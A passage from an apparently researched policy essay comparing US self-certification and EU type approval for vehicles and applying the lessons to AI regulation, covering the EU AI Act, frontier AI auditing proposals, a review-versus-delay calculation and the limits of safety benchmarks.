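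The delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The Omnibus moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. So no provider has yet had to put a system through internal control. Some never will, because a system already on sale when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and new copies of the same "type and model" share the exemption. If the system is intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

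Notified bodies are not ready. The Omnibus cites delays in setting up national frameworks for conformity assessment, and the list of categories in which a body can seek designation became law only with the Omnibus. Bodies that already assess medical devices and other products may assess the AI in them for now, if national authorities have checked certain qualifications. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for those products take effect.

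### General-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform many tasks, and other companies build products on it. Its developer needs no approval before release and does not have to carry out a conformity assessment. Since August 2025, developers have had duties on documentation and copyright, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Developers can cite their adherence to a voluntary code of practice as evidence that they comply. The code gives no presumption of conformity, though, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models, according to the European Parliament.

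The AI Office acts mainly after release, as NHTSA does. It can request documents and information and evaluate a model itself, according to *Section 5* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It may then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" these measures, and under Article 101 it can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Although a request sounds weaker than an order, in practice this may not be very different from NHTSA telling a carmaker that a recall looks necessary without yet using its formal powers.

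A recall would work differently for an AI model than for a car. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for every customer at once, which Tesla's software update did not achieve. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, anyone can download them, and a recall cannot retrieve the copies.

The formal channel for complaints about general-purpose models is narrower than NHTSA's, which is open to anyone. Companies that build on a model can report its developer through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A scientific panel can also alert the AI Office to systemic risks.

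The lack of an approval requirement covers the model, but not everything built on it. If OpenAI sold a hiring product built on its own model, it would have to put that product through internal control like any other provider. The AI Office, rather than the national authorities, would supervise it.

### Whether outsiders should check more systems

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in 2021 that the draft Act would hardly ever require its specialised notified bodies, because only biometric systems would need them, and only until harmonised standards existed. The final Act largely fits this prediction for stand-alone systems, but the standards are late, which may delay the outcome they expected. If no harmonised standard covering biometrics is ready by December 2027, every provider with a new biometric system will need outside assessment.

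Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act* (2024), object more broadly that many of the Act's key provisions delegate critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight. Jacobs and colleagues add that internal control checks quality management only once, while the notified-body procedure includes continuing surveillance. They argue that a single inspection can't establish much about a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque, so it matters how the company deals with surprises. Their argument is persuasive but limited, because an audit of this kind mainly examines procedures, and a company that intends to cheat can have excellent ones, as Volkswagen presumably did.

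These arguments do not rely on car approval. Jacobs and colleagues mention vehicles only as an example of products that the Act's procedures do not cover, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius compare the draft Act with EU product-safety law in general.

Germany's testing companies also want more outside assessment. Their association, the TÜV-Verband, warned in 2021 that the draft ignored the risks AI could add to products that had never needed a third-party check. Jacobs and colleagues cite and share this criticism. The association's members sell such checks, so they stand to gain if the EU requires more of them. The accreditation body also stands to gain, though less, because it would have more assessors to accredit. The TÜV-Verband's point about added risk is still a good one.

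Others think the Act is already too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises its "excessive demand on high-risk AI systems" and considers the changes in the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real". More third-party assessment would add fees and waiting time to the existing burden, and would need assessors who may not exist yet. The Act's preamble cites certifiers' limited experience in this field as a reason to restrict their role at first. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to hiring and the other stand-alone uses without a new law, but it must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

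The lack of standards also weakens the case for outside assessment, because a notified body would have to apply the same vague requirements as the provider. The provider would pay the body and could usually choose it, so providers would have an incentive to look for a lenient body, as carmakers do with approval authorities.

Yet the Act requires a notified body to assess biometric systems when standards are missing, while it lets companies assess their own hiring systems whether or not standards exist. The difference has no obvious principle behind it, since a bad hiring system can also do serious harm and is at least as hard to test. The more likely explanation is capacity, because a small number of notified bodies could perhaps handle the makers of facial recognition, but probably not everyone who sells software for recruitment, schools and credit scoring.

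## What AI governance writers conclude from the two systems

Few writers on AI governance directly compare American and European car rules. Most of the comparisons come from people who write about cars. They were already debating the subject in 2016, when NHTSA asked whether self-certification was suitable for self-driving vehicles.

### The argument over cars

In its 2016 *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, NHTSA discussed pre-market approval for automated vehicles but stressed that it did not endorse the idea. The agency wrote that self-certification "historically has worked well" and that serious noncompliance was rare. But hardly any FMVSS covered the functions that let a car drive itself, so a manufacturer's certificate would provide little information about them. With so few standards to apply, an approving agency's staff would at first have to rely on engineering judgement, and manufacturers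 would find their decisions hard to predict.

NHTSA also described a hybrid in which manufacturers would keep certifying whatever an FMVSS covers, and the agency would approve features that no standard covers yet. Once the agency had written a standard for a feature, manufacturers could certify that feature too. Similarly, the AI Act generally requires providers of biometric systems to use an outside assessor until harmonised standards exist. The hybrid sensibly has officials review features that lack tests, but this leaves them with all the hardest cases.

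Pre-market approval would have needed a new law, and Congress has not passed one. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some states have acted instead. California and Texas require a permit before a driverless car may operate on public roads, while Georgia and North Carolina require little beyond registration, insurance and compliance with existing law.

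The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, opposed any move towards approval in *Autonomous Vehicle Developers Should Be Encouraged To Search For Safety* (2016). It argued that approval is slow and expensive, and noted that medical devices take four years longer to win approval in the United States than in Europe. But Europe also requires outside assessment of riskier devices, so the gap is between two kinds of pre-market approval, which weakens the example. The think tank also contrasted the eight years it takes to bring an airliner to market with three or four for a car, but by its own figures flight testing and certification account for only one of those eight years.

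The American Action Forum's better argument comes from the risk theorist Aaron Wildavsky, who distinguished anticipating dangers from recovering well after they appear. Automated cars improve by driving, and a company can apply lessons from one car to the whole fleet. Keeping them off the road therefore delays the knowledge that would make them safer. In the meantime, the Forum expects lawsuits and NHTSA's existing powers to deter carelessness. The strategy is reasonable if somebody notices the harm and can stop it, but NHTSA's trouble getting crash data from Tesla suggests that doing so can take years.

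David Zipper argued for approval in *There's no driving test for self-driving cars in the US* (The Verge, 2022). Americans were then using Tesla's Full Self-Driving on public streets, which Europeans could not do. Zipper thought Europe's caution was wise because NHTSA can usually act only after a pattern of danger emerges, and because partly automated cars have come to resemble aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must approve. The podcaster Ed Niedermeyer told him that approval makes carmakers "measure twice and cut once". Zipper suggested starting small, with checks for obvious problems such as phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no apparent reason.

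The main objection is cost. Finch Fulton, a former transport official, told Zipper that the increase in NHTSA's budget would probably be "astronomical". In 2014 the FAA had more than 6,000 people working on vehicle safety and NHTSA had 90. But 90 is also very few for a system that depends on catching problems after sale. Europeans sometimes envy the American investigations. When ETSC criticised the Dutch approval of Tesla's software, it pointed to NHTSA's two open inquiries and complained that Europe could not do the same.

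### From cars to AI in general

Missy Cummings, an engineer who became NHTSA's senior safety adviser in late 2021, draws lessons for all AI in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argues that driving software and language models both make statistical guesses from training data and cannot detect when a guess is not good enough, so their failures are hard to predict. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus because its software used the dimensions of an ordinary bus and discarded the sensor readings that showed where the bus ended.

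Cummings concludes that companies should not police themselves, and that agencies should issue permits and define the conditions in which an AI system may operate. This is close to the European rules for automated vehicles, though she does not propose type approval by name. One of her main examples, 758 complaints of phantom braking in Teslas, has since weakened. The complaints appear to have prompted the investigation that NHTSA closed in July 2026, so a regulator that had held back the software because of them might have gained little.

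Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer draw the opposite lesson from driverless cars in the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, and they argue that Congress could have prevented some of these deaths by passing either of two bills in 2017 that would have helped bring driverless cars to market. They call the deaths caused by excessive caution an "invisible graveyard". They want Congress to stop the states from regulating the development of leading AI models.

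Frazier and Thierer mention neither self-certification nor type approval, and their story is awkward for opponents of approval. Driverless cars spread slowly in a country that had no federal approval requirement, although state permits and a cap on exemptions from the FMVSS may have contributed. Frazier and Thierer also judge a 2017 decision by safety evidence that came later. Still, they are right that people can see who a bad product kills but not who a delayed one would have saved.

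### Proposals for frontier AI

The main proposals for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are based on approaches from other industries. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the FAA's process for certifying aircraft. A company would need permission before training a model with more than some large amount of computing power. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and on experiments to test each one. The company could release the model only if the model met every requirement, and would have safety duties after release.

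In *An FDA for AI*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) consider the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval of medicines as a model for AI. They see its appeal, since the regulator can both demand tests and veto the product, and a company that will need approval for its next drug has good reason to behave well with this one. But a drug is a particular molecule, and regulators have decades of experience with how drugs do harm, such as by damaging the liver. Developers and their customers keep modifying AI models, and nobody can list everything that a new model might do, let alone assign probabilities. Follow-up is poor even for medicines. Companies had promised 85 studies of drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26. Carpenter and Ezell treat these as problems to work on and do not claim that approval is impossible.

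*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts audit AI companies, by analogy with checks on corporate accounts, consumer products and the food supply. The auditors would see confidential information, verify safety claims and examine each company as a whole. This would fall between the two car systems, because an outsider would check the work but no authority would have to consent to a release. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper also calls for rules to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, a familiar worry in European type approval.

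Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at nine auditing regimes, including the one for aircraft but none for cars. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, which might require hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction. Their evidence shows how governments divide auditing work between public and private bodies, but they did not measure how well the nine regimes worked, so it does not show which division makes people safer.

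*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. That power would apply much earlier in development than EU type approval does for a car.

### What safety records can show

Supporters of approval often point to aviation's safety record. Zipper cites research by the economist Ian Savage, who found 0.07 deaths per billion passenger miles in US aviation from 2000 to 2009, about a hundredth of the rate for cars and trucks. But professional pilots and air traffic control also make flying safer. The FAA told NHTSA that it deals with few manufacturers and only rarely has to approve an entirely new airliner. Its approval is also fallible. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019,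 killing 346 people.

Europe's lower road death rates are no better as evidence for type approval. When Zipper wrote, the death rate per person in France was about a third of the American one. As he acknowledges, Europeans drive less, drive more slowly in cities and take more buses and trains, and type approval causes none of these differences. Some European rules are also stricter, such as the requirement that new models warn or resist a driver who exceeds the speed limit. But the United States could adopt that rule and still let carmakers certify that they meet it. RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* rightly lists stricter requirements and prior approval as separate differences. If American cars nearly always meet American standards, as NHTSA believes, checking them earlier against the same standards would save few lives. Most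 of the benefit of prior approval would have to come from addressing dangers that no standard covers.

Comparing how cars perform in similar crashes is more informative. Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues did this in *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles* (2018), from a project led by the University of Michigan with SAFER, a Swedish road safety centre. They collected detailed records of American and European crashes involving cars from model year 2003 onwards. For each region, they built a statistical model of the risk that a front-seat occupant would be killed or seriously injured, given factors such as age, seat-belt use and, except in rollovers, the change of speed. They then applied both models to the same American crashes and to the same European ones, which removes much of the effect of where and how people drive.

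| Crashes | Estimated risk in US-regulated cars | Estimated risk in EU-regulated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Front and side, American crashes | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Front and side, European crashes | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Rollovers, American crashes | 7.1% | 12.8% |
| Rollovers, European crashes | 6.7% | 10.3% |

European cars probably protect people better in front and side crashes, and American cars in rollovers, but the uncertainty is large enough that any of these differences could be zero. Flannagan and colleagues had too little data to include pedestrians and cyclists, and they could not exclude other explanations, such as buyers in one region choosing safer cars. A carmakers' association paid for the work. In further analyses, they found that European driver-side mirrors were better for changing lanes and that American headlamps made pedestrians easier to see.

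Differences in standards and kinds of vehicle would explain such a mixed pattern more easily than differences in approval procedures would. The study can't prove this, but it does not support the view that type approval makes cars safer in all respects.

### When a review is worth the delay

If safety records cannot settle the matter, a simple calculation can at least show what it depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a product has a serious flaw, *c* the share of such flaws that a review would catch, *H* the harm that a flaw would do before a recall ended it, and *D* the benefit lost while everybody waits. A review is worthwhile when

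*p* × *c* × *H* > *D*

In an example with invented numbers, a driver-assistance feature has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and a review would catch 40% of such flaws. A flawed version kills five people a month until the carmaker fixes it. The review takes six months, and the feature would otherwise save one life a month, so the delay would lead to six deaths.

| Invented case | Deaths caused by a flaw | Average deaths a review prevents | Lives lost to delay |
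|---|---|---|---|
| Recall fixes every car after 12 months | 60 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Recall fixes every car after 36 months | 180 | 7.2 | 6 |
| Recall after 12 months, but 40% of cars go unrepaired for five more years | 180 | 7.2 | 6 |
| Recall after 36 months, and a review catches only 5% of flaws | 180 | 0.9 | 6 |

If a recall is quick and complete, the review causes more deaths than it prevents. The two numbers are equal when the recall takes 30 months. Real cases can last that long. NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's cameras was still open three years after the fatal crash it covers. An incomplete recall, like a late one, makes the review more beneficial.

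The formula treats *p* as fixed, but a company may take more care if it expects a review, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, or if it fears a lawsuit. The formula still helps locate the disagreements, since Frazier and Thierer are mostly arguing about *D* and Zipper about *H*. For AI, *c* may be the hardest of the four to estimate, because a review catches few flaws if its tests do not predict how the product will behave.

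### Crash tests and benchmarks

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to score AI models, cannot do for AI what crash tests do for cars. If a car withstands a crash at 100 km/h, engineers expect it to withstand a slower one, because they understand the forces involved. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a language model answers as it does, so a good score guarantees little about its behaviour outside the test.

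They demonstrated the problem on 11 language models. They took 160 dangerous requests from an existing safety benchmark, ten in each of 16 categories, which a safe model should refuse. They produced 20 versions of each, changing details such as capitalization and the wording of the instructions but not the request itself, and used another AI model to judge all 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points from one version to another, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20.

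These were fairly small models, so the figures are a poor guide to the frontier systems of late 2026, but the experiment shows that a score based on one fixed wording can mislead. NHTSA foresaw much the same problem in 2016. If dummy pedestrians always appeared at the same places on a test track, a manufacturer could program the car to stop there, so the agency wanted the freedom to vary its tests. AI assessors can also vary their tests and report the worst of 20 results.

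The contrast between AI and cars is also less sharp than Stanovsky and colleagues suggest. Regulators misjudged early air bags even though the physics was known, and crash tests could not have revealed how inattentive drivers would become with Autopilot on. Engineers can predict from theory how some parts of a modern car will behave, such as the bumper, but not others, such as driving software, which is more like a language model in this respect.

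Their argument weakens the case for both approval and self-certification, since both depend on tests before sale. It probably weakens self-certification more, because without an objective test a company has nothing definite to certify. An approval authority can still demand more evidence, restrict where people may use the product or use its judgement, though that judgement may be poor. NHTSA's power over defects does not depend on such tests, but the agency usually uses it only after crashes.

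Stanovsky and colleagues would stop basing regulation on benchmarks. They would require human oversight and audits of the system's actual output for high-risk uses, and clear warnings for other uses. Autopilot also relied on human supervision, and it is a discouraging precedent. The researchers acknowledge that the human could become a rubber stamp, and they call for work on keeping people engaged.

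### Updates, copies and harm that a recall cannot undo

Software updates make recalls easier, as they did for Autopilot, but they make approval harder, because a developer that changes its model every few weeks might need a new approval each time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that audit findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, with new reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring between reviews. Another option is to approve a range of changes in advance, much as the AI Act requires no new assessment for changes that the provider planned for.

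Model weights can be stolen even before release, and no recall can retrieve the copies. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody, whereas a thief could take and use an AI model that its developer never released. This is why Salvador wants security requirements in place before training begins. Approval just before sale, as Europe requires for cars, would come too late to prevent such a theft.

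Even a complete recall can come too late. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after testing it for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered all the remaining stock, but more than 100 people had died. A simple toxicity test would have prevented the deaths and caused almost no delay.

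Salvador worries that future models could help people create dangerous pathogens. If they did, *H* might be enormous from the first misuse, and a review could be worthwhile even if it caught only a small share of flaws, provided the chance of such a disaster is not extremely small. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, and car recall records do not help to make one.
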